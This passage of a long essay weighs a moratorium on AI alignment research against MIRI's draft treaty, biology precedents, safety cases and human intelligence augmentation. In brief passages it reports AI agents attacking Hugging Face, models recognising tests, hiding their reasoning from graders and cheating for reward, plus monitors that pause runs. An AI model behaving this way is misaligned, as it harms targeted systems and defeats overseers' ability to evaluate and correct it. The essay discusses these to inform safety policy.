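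Training methods are the hardest to classify. RLHF uses much the same procedure as training a model to solve harder mathematics problems, so an inspector who read the code might find that the two programs differed mainly in how they scored the model's outputs. RLHF also makes a model more useful, so even an honest researcher could not say whether a moratorium should cover it.

Interpretability is easier to separate from capabilities research, since researchers can study an existing model without training a better one. But understanding how a network performs a task may help someone build one that performs it more efficiently. Evaluations carry a similar risk. Regulators can use a test to learn whether a model can break into computers, but developers can also use it to improve the model's score. Few people drafting a moratorium would forbid such tests, because without them nobody would know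 which models to worry about.

Pure theory is the hardest kind of work to police, because an inspector can examine only people and their papers. A correct theory of how minds pursue goals might also show somebody how to build a mind with far less computing power than today's systems need, so pure theory may not be the safest kind of work, even though it needs no chips and has few customers.

### What MIRI's draft agreement restricts

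MIRI's governance team drafted rules of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement is a development ban that might last for decades. It also restricts some research, because better algorithms would otherwise undo its limits on hardware. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, work that now needs 16 leading AI chips would need about a fifteenth of one chip, and inspectors might have to monitor home computers.

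Article VIII restricts research only if it would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation required;
- methods for training AI across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on computation;
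- advances in the manufacture of AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. A Research Controls division, staffed by representatives of the member countries, would sort restricted work into two classes. Scientists could continue *controlled* research if they let the division monitor and review it. Governments would have to prevent anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing *prohibited* research.

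Alignment research appears neither in the list nor among the exemptions. Read literally, Article VIII would not restrict most of it. Interpretability and evaluations are not training methods, and most theory would not materially advance anyone toward superintelligence. A new way to make models honest would also be legal, unless it made them significantly more capable. The division would have had difficulty deciding whether to allow RLHF.

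In the notes to the article, Scher and colleagues suggest a wider ban, which would need to cover all research that *might* make AI more capable or more efficient to train. That could include much interpretability research. The difference matters because the division can propose new boundaries, and the agreement's Director-General can change them immediately in an emergency. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the American and Chinese governments both approve it.

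The limits on computation would affect alignment researchers more directly. They depend on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and the run may use only techniques on an official whitelist |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

For further training of models that already exist, the prohibition begins at 10²³.

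Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Researchers could therefore train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens without asking permission, which is plenty for many alignment experiments. The experiment by Chen and colleagues took half an hour of training on one chip. If the chip was an Nvidia H100 running at full speed, that took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about a five-thousandth of the lowest limit.

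The whitelist is a bigger obstacle because a new alignment method would not be on it. Nobody could try the method in a larger run until officials added it or made an exception. The agreement does allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, which may exceed even the strictest limit.

Researchers would also lose some privacy. Officials could interview them, track their jobs, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, including many alignment groups. Anyone who stumbled on a restricted result would have a secure channel for reporting it.

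All this would be a nuisance for alignment researchers, but it is not a moratorium on their research. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, has a clause inviting governments to contribute money to alignment and interpretability research. The corresponding article of the November version has no such clause. But Scher and colleagues describe a later stage in which the world turns to building superintelligence safely, and they list alignment research first among the problems to work on. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one purpose of the agreement is to allow time for "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds".

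### Three restrictions in biology

Biologists have more experience with halting research. Recombinant DNA experiments splice genetic material from one organism into another. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic. Mirror life would be bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, and immune systems might not recognise them.

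| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gain of function, 2014–17 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for it | 11 scientists, in a published letter | The US government | 38 scientists, in the journal *Science* |
| Scope | Giving bacteria new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes; joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself | New federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals | Attempts to create mirror bacteria |
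| Exemptions | Other gene splicing, with a plea for caution over animal DNA | Most studies of natural strains; projects urgently needed for health or security | Work on mirror-image molecules, for example as drugs |
| Duration | About seven months | Just over three years | No end date |
| How it ended | A conference replaced it with safety rules | Officials replaced it with reviews before funding | It continues unless strong evidence shows that mirror life would be safe |

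The recombinant DNA pause ended at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. The resulting guidelines still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, as Scher and colleagues mention. Biologists then developed bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and this safety research helped them resume the work. Over the next few years, American officials relaxed the rules as the feared accidents failed to happen.

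The gain-of-function pause is the best precedent for a moratorium on alignment research, because many of the scientists it affected thought they were doing safety work. They wanted to recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. The government stopped funding them anyway, since an escaped virus could start the pandemic they were trying to prevent. But the pause was too broad. It covered attempts to adapt the MERS virus to mice, which researchers needed for testing treatments, and officials soon exempted several of these projects. By the end, they had let roughly half of the affected projects resume. The pause also did not bind private funders or laboratories abroad.

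The closest equivalent in AI would be a pause on building systems with dangerous new abilities in order to study them. Halting interpretability research or tests for deception would be more like halting work on vaccines and laboratory safety.

The call against mirror life resembles a development ban because it rules out creating a particular organism but leaves most related chemistry alone. The scientists who made it also had the advantage of acting early, as they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

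### If a ban fails

One reason to continue alignment research is that governments may never agree to a development ban, or may be unable to keep one in force. Scher and colleagues warn that national leaders might have to choose between keeping the agreement, at the risk that a secret project builds a superintelligence, and abandoning it to build one themselves. The right choice would depend on how much people had learned about alignment by then.

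Suppose the secret project has a 70% chance of killing everyone, so keeping the ban gives humanity a 30% chance of survival. If alignment research stopped long ago, an official project might have only a 5% chance of a good outcome, and the leaders should keep the ban. But if research has raised the official project's chance to 50%, they can do better by going ahead. In this emergency, the research improves humanity's chances by 20 percentage points. Like any insurance, it may never be needed.

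A defender of the moratorium can reply that insurance makes people careless. If the official project's real chance of success is 10%, but impressive research has convinced the leaders that it is 50%, they will give up a 30% chance for a 10% one. This is false assurance again, and it would be a serious danger in a panic. But leaders could also panic without the research, and then fewer people could tell them that the official project would probably fail.

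A defender could also propose to restart research when the ban begins to look shaky. The trouble is that a rich government can hire more researchers, but some steps have to follow others. If *s* years of the work must happen in sequence, and the rest would take the present field *w* years, a field *n* times as large needs at least

*s* + *w*/*n* years.

If *s* is 12 and *w* is 18, a field ten times its present size would need 13.8 years to finish. A government with five years' warning would run out of time, however much it spent. If researchers had already done ten of the twelve years of sequential work, the enlarged field would need only 3.8 more years, even if none of the other work had been done.

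Part of the sequence is training researchers, which takes years, and people who leave a forbidden field will find other careers. Another part is observation. If 300 independent systems each run for a year without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that the annual failure rate is below about 1%. Running more systems would give the same result sooner, unless the fault takes five years to appear or the systems are copies of one model, which are hardly independent.

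Augmented researchers might do twelve years of thinking in one year, but a fault that takes five years to appear would still take five years. Their speed also would not help if the ban failed before they existed.

### What regulators need to know

Even a regulator who only wants to limit AI needs some results from alignment research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Researchers at Anthropic who sketched some safety cases for AI wanted a clear argument that others could check and that would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. They thought a mathematical guarantee was probably out of reach.

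In September 2026, about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommendations include not rewarding models for cheating, measuring whether models recognise that they are in a test, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects a dangerous action. They also include hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders, because a model that loses points for revealing a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out.

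OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi was not sure OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would put the company far ahead of current practice.

These guidelines depend on alignment research. Researchers discovered that models recognise tests and can learn to hide their reasoning, but they still have to work out how much of either a regulator should tolerate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the current state of alignment research as one reason for training the company's leading models without live internet access. Further research might justify loosening that rule if the results are encouraging, or tightening it if they are not.

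OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026 and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits could change as confidence in alignment techniques grows. Without alignment research, regulators would have to leave such limits unchanged or raise them without good evidence.

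The proposal measures capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. InfoCom points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. Even a reliable figure would show only how capable a model is, so a regulator would need other evidence about what the model might do with that capability.

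A defender of the moratorium can answer that regulators don't need any of this to impose a limit. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ operations without a safety case. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. A safety case written by the company that wants to build the system can also easily give false assurance. These are good arguments for starting with a crude limit and for not trusting companies' own safety cases.

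Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed restrictions once, among other conditions, the alignment field has a record of solving problems over many years and experts agree on methods that would work for a superintelligence. These two conditions don't help decide when to end a moratorium on alignment research, because nobody could meet either one while the research was banned. The moratorium would have to become permanent or end for some worse reason, such as impatience.

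This is what the common remark that a ban only buys time means in practice. Soares and Yudkowsky can reply that augmented people will do the research later, but those people would have to start the years-long record from the beginning, under a ban that was already old and perhaps weakening.

### Who would stop?

Researchers who worry about doing harm might comply with a voluntary moratorium, but companies would continue to make their models obedient because customers pay for it. The field would mainly lose the work furthest from any product, including the search for hidden problems, which Dai considers most valuable.

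In the earlier example based on Dai's argument, a 5% annual chance of solving the hidden problems gave researchers about a 40% chance of solving them before the release in year ten. Suppose half of the people working on hidden problems join a moratorium and the companies ignore it. If the annual chance falls to 2.5%, the chance over ten years falls to about 22%, and the release still comes in year ten.

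A law could bind the companies too. But inspectors would then have to examine the companies' training runs for forbidden alignment work, and with that much access they could look for forbidden capability work instead. The moratorium that the 1974 letter called for was easier to arrange, because few laboratories could do the experiments and the people in them mostly knew one another, whereas anyone with a rented chip can now retrain a small language model.

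### Does alignment research need advanced models?

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2023 that pausing AI development would hurt alignment research. She wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study. Researchers theorized, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and she thought much of this work was unproductive or misleading. She expected that progress would stall again during a pause, and that false speculation would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute it.

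Some later events support her. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. They appeared when a limited number of people inside the company used a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment, and then restored limited access. Researchers could not have found these failures in GPT-3, which could not do such tasks.

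Other evidence suggests that older or smaller models are often enough for alignment research. The methods that Chen's agents found on a small model also worked on larger ones. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 did not end its alignment research. In August, when much of its work had to wait for more secure systems, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to them first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. The broader September pause covered both training and testing of the most capable models, so it may have interrupted some useful experiments. A pause this short can't show whether a field would stagnate over ten years.

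Critics of Belrose also objected that the failure of the earlier theories does not show that the newer experiments are succeeding. A chatbot that behaves well may only have learned to play a pleasant character. This is a fair objection to her optimism, but it gives researchers more reason to examine advanced models, since they cannot tell from theory alone whether there is more to a model than that character.

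Belrose argued against a development ban, but a ban would not take away existing models. Under the draft agreement, researchers could keep studying the models of 2026, which are much stronger than any she could have used in 2023. They could not study faults that appear only in still stronger models. Her argument is stronger against a research moratorium without a development ban, because companies would keep building models with new faults that alignment researchers would not be allowed to study.

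Someone who wants to slow AI down might find her claim alarming, because if every lesson requires a more dangerous model, alignment research becomes an excuse to build one. That is a good reason to forbid building dangerous models for research, but not to forbid research on models that companies have built anyway.

### Delay and review

People who fear particular kinds of alignment research could ask for much narrower rules than a moratorium. Suppose someone invents a method that makes models more honest and more capable. The inventor could share it with a few trusted alignment groups and publish it two years later. The delay would achieve less if outsiders rediscovered the method in the meantime, but they would have to develop it themselves.

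The main drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can find mistakes. In 2018, MIRI began keeping most of its new results private by default, and two years later Soares announced that the main research push had largely failed. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, but it is risky in a field where researchers are often wrong about their own ideas. It can also hold back technology that protects people. Cryptography, for example, now protects ordinary bank accounts. Scher and colleagues mention that American arms-export rules limited private work on it until 1996, because the government classed it with military equipment.

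Delaying publication would not help if the experiment itself is dangerous. Researchers could submit a project for review if it required an AI with dangerous new abilities or would probably help others train a stronger one. The draft agreement's *controlled* class would suit such projects, since it would let work continue while officials monitored it. Interpretability research on existing models would usually need no review.

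Reviewers would make mistakes. Suppose a field has 200 projects, of which 10 are risky. Reviewers catch 8 of those and wrongly hold up 19 of the 190 harmless ones. A moratorium would also stop the 2 risky projects the reviewers missed, along with the other 171 harmless ones.

Review can also be too lax. After the gain-of-function pause ended, American funding agencies sent only a few projects to the new review panel in its first several years, and critics complained that the definition of risky work was too narrow. Reviewers in 2017 might well have approved RLHF, which most researchers then thought impractical, and so missed the field's best-known case of spillover. A moratorium might have prevented that spillover, whose effect Christiano and Habryka estimated in weeks, but it would also have stopped nearly all the alignment research that people have done since.

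## What would human augmentation have to show?

Leaving alignment to smarter successors requires that such people come to exist. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky hope for many researchers, one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, who would work on alignment for years or decades. These researchers would keep ordinary human motives. They would not become superintelligences, and would only need to be smart enough to work out how to design a safe one, rather than growing it through training as companies do with today's systems.

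AI development would have to stop before augmentation could help. Soares and Yudkowsky say that augmentation could not save anyone from an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. Even if AI helped biologists produce augmented people sooner, they would probably still come too late. Soares and Yudkowsky offer augmentation as one option among several and admit that they are not experts in the biotechnology. Their optimism comes partly from conversations with biotech researchers who see promising near-term approaches.

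To justify leaving alignment to augmented people, advocates would have to meet at least five burdens:

1. Augmentation must produce people well beyond today's best researchers.
2. Those people must have better judgement as well as higher test scores.
3. They must still care about everyone else after the enhancement.
4. They must be ready, and finish the work, before somebody builds a lethal AI.
5. The public must accept the methods that produce them.

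Soares and Yudkowsky do not quantify the gain needed. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen aims for many people seven standard deviations above the mean. He works on intelligence amplification and is convinced that it is humanity's only way forward. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so his target is an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that by chance, so probably nobody ever has.

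Benson-Tilsen chose such a high target because he thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that today's population cannot solve in the few decades available, which is a guess about how hard alignment is. An ordinary IQ test also couldn't confirm that a person had reached the target, because IQ tests rank people against one another and there would be nobody to rank that person against. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA means human intelligence amplification), he uses a lower threshold, counting a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points as strong.

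### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Clinics already offer the technique behind the simplest form of augmentation, though mainly to reduce the risk of disease. A couple having IVF often gets several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. If the couple picks the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain over a random choice is

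*m* × *r* × 10.6 IQ points.

Here *m* is the expected highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each embryo. For ten embryos, *m* is about 1.54. The correlation *r* measures how well the score predicts differences between siblings. The last figure is the typical spread of IQ among siblings, who differ less than strangers do. If *r* is 0.3, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains about 5 IQ points on average.

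A correlation of 0.3 is too high for published scores when comparing siblings. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, used data from 6,972 unrelated people and 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales, about a third of whom took the cognitive tests at any one age. In early adulthood, the correlation between the polygenic score and general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated people but 0.15 within twin pairs. Among unrelated people, the score also reflects advantages that whole families share, most of which Lin and colleagues could explain by socioeconomic status. Those advantages don't help in choosing between one couple's embryos, which would all have the same parents. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* also identifies embryo selection as a case where the within-family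 figure matters.

With a correlation of 0.15, the gain falls to about 2.4 points, or between 1 and 4 given the statistical uncertainty in the correlation. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then, and warned that the result for any particular child was very uncertain. If the average gain is 2.4 points, a randomly chosen sibling would still outscore the selected child more than 40% of the time.

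The table shows the gain in IQ points for other correlations and numbers of embryos.

| Embryos | *r* = 0.15 | *r* = 0.30 | *r* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

A better score helps much more than extra embryos. Commercial developers claim within-family correlations of around 0.45, after correcting for the unreliability of short intelligence tests, but outsiders cannot fully check a score if the company keeps its formula secret. Gwern's *Embryo selection* estimated an upper limit of 9 points for ten embryos, assuming a score that captured all the influence of common genetic variants then known from population studies. Even that limit is far below the 30 points that Benson-Tilsen counts as strong.

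These figures are also predictions, since nobody has followed selected children into adulthood. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic embryo screening experimental and says most of the evidence comes from modelling. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which tested scores for breast cancer risk, advises against using such screening on its own in routine care. Proving a gain as small as 2.4 points would take a trial with about 600 children in each of two groups, and years of waiting until they were old enough for reliable tests.

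Small average gains could still matter if enough people had them, because they have a large effect at the extremes. If everyone's IQ rose by 2.4 points, the number of people above 160 would roughly double. But if only 2% of parents used selection, that number would rise by about 2%. Either way, society would get somewhat more people as capable as today's best researchers, and hardly anyone more capable.

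### Stronger methods

The method Benson-Tilsen expects to work is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell with an edited or assembled genome. One version would repeat embryo selection many times without waiting for each generation to grow up. Lab workers would make cells in a dish divide as they do when the body produces eggs and sperm, keep the best results, combine them, and start again. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score by about 1.1 standard deviations. Benson-Tilsen thinks repeated selection could raise it by more than 10, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, if someone first develops a way to make cells divide like this in the lab.

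He multiplies 10 by a correlation of about one third and gets a gain of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points. But his correlation comes from predictions across the population. With the within-family figure of 0.15, the gain would be about 22 points, and with the commercial figure of 0.45 it would be about 67. His target is 105 points above the mean, so even the largest gain would reach it only if the parents were already exceptional. All three estimates also depend on the effects of genetic variants continuing to add up far beyond the observed range.

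Evolution gives a reason for caution too. If a simple genetic change could make people cleverer without any drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it already. Benson-Tilsen answers that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy is a serious burden during a famine, but not for someone with plenty to eat. This is plausible for some variants, but it doesn't show which other drawbacks would appear in people with thousands of favourable variants at once.

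The main technical obstacle is that nobody knows how to give such a cell the right epigenetic state, meaning the pattern of chemical marks that turns genes on and off in a healthy embryo. In September 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University reported putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs, making the nuclei discard half their chromosomes, and fertilising the eggs. Only about 9% of the fertilised eggs developed to roughly the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected to need at least another decade of research before any clinical trial.

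Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene editor made for him, which corrected a single mutation in his liver. Raising intelligence would mean changing many genes in the brain, which is much harder to reach. One commenter under *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* estimated that making a genius would take a few hundred edits to a single cell at the start of life, but changes to billions of cells in an adult. Many of the genes involved also have their effect before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for adults is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but no trial has yet shown any gain.

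Brain-computer interfaces have made more visible progress. By late 2025, about a dozen people had a Neuralink implant, which has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed patients control a computer by thought. But this restores a lost ability and does not improve anyone's reasoning. Engineers don't know what signals a computer should send back to the brain to make it think better. Benson-Tilsen therefore sees more promise in linking distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and letting the neurons learn to use the link. He guesses that a major effect within one brain would require more than a million connections, about a thousand times as many as Neuralink's implant has. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

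Uploading is the most distant of these routes. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 others mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres. Uploading would also require understanding how neurons work as well as how they are connected. According to Benson-Tilsen, scientists have a fairly good understanding of events in a neuron that take less than a second, but know little about those that take more than five seconds, which thinking also depends on.

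No route has therefore met the first burden, though germline engineering comes closest in theory. *FAQ: why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* suggests a sensible test for new proposals, which is whether there is good reason to believe that the method raises general intelligence at all. It argues that finding such a reason is a key difficulty, and that a method which passes the test could probably be developed into a strong one.

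### Cleverer or wiser?

Soares and Yudkowsky want people who can tell a real solution to alignment from one that only looks right, a skill that no IQ test measures. In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, researchers believed in 60% of unsound schemes. For augmented researchers' beliefs to be right nine times out of ten on the same figures, they could believe in only about one unsound scheme in a thousand.

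Benson-Tilsen himself gives reasons to doubt that a higher IQ would bring the skill. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he suggests that alignment research depends more than most technical work on patience, humility about one's own ideas, and the ability to stay oriented with little guidance from experiments. He compares raising intelligence alone to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

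How much raising intelligence would improve judgement depends on how strongly the two are correlated. As an illustration, if the correlation were 0.3 and raising intelligence raised judgement accordingly, a person seven standard deviations above average in intelligence would be only about two above average in judgement, a level that more than 100 million people already exceed. A project could do better by creating thousands of such people and choosing those with the best judgement, but it would need a way to recognise them.

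One commenter under the same post thinks a version of this experiment has already happened. The commenter estimated that several million people have an IQ above 145, and observed that almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are not trying to reduce the danger from AI. They concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen apparently replied that this was probably his most important open question, and that it made influencing other traits, for instance through good parenting, more valuable.

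The evidence is weaker than it seems. Many of these people may never have studied the arguments about AI, and others may have studied them and reasonably disagreed. Some may agree but prefer other work, or think they would be bad at alignment research. Still, advocates of augmentation can't assume that cleverer people would share their view of alignment, since few of the cleverest people alive do.

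Researchers could test whether higher intelligence would help with alignment before anyone genetically engineers a baby. They could give people of very different measured ability the same flawed alignment proposals, including some with planted faults, and see who finds the faults. If people at the top of the range are much better at this than people slightly below them, that would be some evidence that even higher intelligence would help. If scores level off, an augmentation project should look for whatever else distinguishes the best reviewers.

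### Would enhanced people and uploads be safe?

Soares and Yudkowsky say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems do not. They expect to be able to manage a group of enhanced researchers if its members are visibly altruistic at the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but they think this problem is much easier than aligning an AI because engineers would be dealing with familiar minds.

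A critic of Yudkowsky has argued that if we cannot trust a powerful AI because nobody can take its mind apart and check it, then to be consistent we should also fear a person with an IQ of 300 and the usual human appetite for status. Another commenter replied that people already care about others to some extent, and would probably continue to unless someone radically changed their brains. A chatbot, by contrast, may give kind answers without having anything like kindness behind them.

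The reply is convincing for modest gains, because we all have some experience of very clever people, and they are not obviously less kind than anyone else. But that experience doesn't extend to people with an IQ of 205, so advocates face a trade-off between their first and third burdens. We can be fairly sure of a person's values after a small gain, but that gain may not be enough for alignment. The larger the gain, the less we can rely on experience to predict the person's values.

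Upbringing could matter as much as biology. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes several ways that enhanced people might turn out badly even if the treatment itself does not change their values. Parents who volunteer for an untested technology may be unusually reckless, and may raise their children to be the same. A child who is always the cleverest person in the room may become overconfident, and a child persecuted by others may stop caring about them. A small, close group of enhanced people might share the same mistakes and correct one another less. Benson-Tilsen lists these as possibilities, and says that many of them, as stated, do not match his own beliefs.

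He considers uploads the riskiest of the methods he surveys. The deeper parts of the brain, which do a lot to shape what people want, vary more in structure than the cortex and would be harder to model accurately. Programmers would probably fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work, and could end up with a clever mind whose values had changed. An upload could also grow beyond the size a skull allows. Even a partly successful emulation might teach AI developers how to build a more powerful machine.

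Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Bourgon's 2024 strategy update disagreed about uploads. One feared that even the nicest person, given superhuman ability and millions of years of subjective time, might destroy humanity by accident, perhaps through a physics experiment. Another replied that such a mind should also be far better at foreseeing and preventing mistakes. The second commenter suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them all gradually, so that none gained too much power over the rest.

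Whether the first commenter is right depends on how long the upload would run and how powerful it would become. If the risk of a fatal mistake were one in a million per subjective year, the chance of at least one would be about 63% over a million years and about one in 20,000 over fifty. The objection is serious for an upload that becomes a superintelligence and rules indefinitely, but weak for an uploaded researcher who works under supervision for a few decades. A third participant ranked a moratorium on AI first, uploads second, and AI built by machine learning last, and the commenter who feared accidents broadly agreed.

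### Which side would they work for?

Enhanced people could keep ordinary values and still make the danger worse, because ordinary values already lead many clever people to work at AI companies. Benson-Tilsen sets out both sides of this argument in two essays. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if many geniuses were curing diseases, and that cleverer AI researchers would see sooner that they were building something lethal. He also argues that aligning AI takes more new ideas than failing to align it, because developers can cause a disaster by accident but have to understand a great deal to avoid one. More intelligence should then help the people trying to avoid disaster more than it helps other developers.

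The same essay contains a shorter argument, known as the reversal test. It assumes that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI. Since it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. But the assumption about less intelligent people is doubtful, because they might take centuries longer to build a superintelligence, or never build one. The second essay adds that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in intelligence in either direction might weaken society's ability to control dangerous research.

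That essay also gives reasons to expect augmentation to help AI development more than alignment. AI developers have many experiments to run in parallel and can easily tell which ones worked. They have more money to attract talent, and moderately clever people can do much of the work. Alignment may benefit mainly from a few extremely clever people. If so, the early and weak forms of augmentation would be the most dangerous, because they would produce many moderately clever people whom AI companies can use but few of the extremely clever people alignment needs.

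A development ban would change this by closing off careers that enhanced people might otherwise choose. However, *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that a ban is easiest to enforce against huge computing centres, while augmentation would most help theorists who need only ideas and an ordinary computer. Governments would have to enforce the ban against people cleverer than their inspectors. Augmenting only a few carefully chosen researchers would avoid some of this trouble, and Soares and Yudkowsky speak of a "crack team". But Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access to augmentation would be largely infeasible and hard to justify.

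### Growing up, and getting permission

Time is the most obvious difficulty for any method that starts with an embryo. A commenter under *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Nobody can produce such a child yet. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, someone who appears to be Benson-Tilsen suggested that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong germline methods technically possible within 5 to 10 years. Together, these estimates mean the first enhanced researchers would start work in 25 to 35 years, or roughly 2051 to 2061, and they would then need years or decades to solve alignment.

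That schedule leaves no room for failure. The first children might be unhealthy, or no cleverer than their siblings, and each correction would take many more years to test. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of projects that funders might support, acknowledges that methods for future children are harder to improve by trial and error than other kinds of engineering. One sceptic in the comments expected doctors to want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health first, and guessed that gains of even 20 or 30 points were about 50 years away. A former researcher in the field, commenting on Benson-Tilsen's overview, did not think there was time for even one generation, and had moved to alignment.

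*New cause area* replies that speeding up augmentation by ten years would still meaningfully reduce the danger if AI takes 40 or 50 years to arrive. At the 2% annual risk used earlier, having successors ready in 35 years instead of 45 raises the chance of surviving the wait from about 40% to 49%. This is a good reason to fund the work now. But that is still only about an even chance, so humanity also needs to prepare for the successors arriving too late.

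Winning public consent could add further delay, because supporters of augmentation would have to persuade governments to permit one feared technology while asking them to forbid another. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (2024) reports that embryo screening already worries many clinicians, patients and lawyers, and germline editing is far more contentious. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

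A separate problem is that embryos, unlike adults considering a brain implant, cannot consent. Benson-Tilsen suggests also selecting for exceptional health and sanity, which would benefit the children but would still be done without their consent. It would also be wrong to force them to work on alignment when they grew up. If one in twenty chose to, a project that wanted 1,000 researchers would have to create 20,000 children. At his rough estimate of $100,000 each, this would cost about $2 billion, not counting the cost of raising them. Finding 20,000 willing families seems harder than finding the money.

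### Does augmentation need alignment research to stop?

The augmentation plan does not require a halt to alignment research. Geneticists do not need the computing power that alignment researchers use, and people move between the two fields in both directions. The former augmentation researcher who now works on alignment said that Benson-Tilsen had gone the opposite way, and neither suggested shutting down the other's field.

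Augmentation would benefit from alignment research in ways that its advocates rarely mention. The proposed test of judgement, for example, would need alignment schemes with known faults to check whether people can recognise a sound one. Researchers now find such faults by proposing ideas and seeing how they fail. Uploading would also need someone to check whether an emulation still had the original person's values or had only learned to give reassuring answers, which is close to the problem of detecting a scheming AI.

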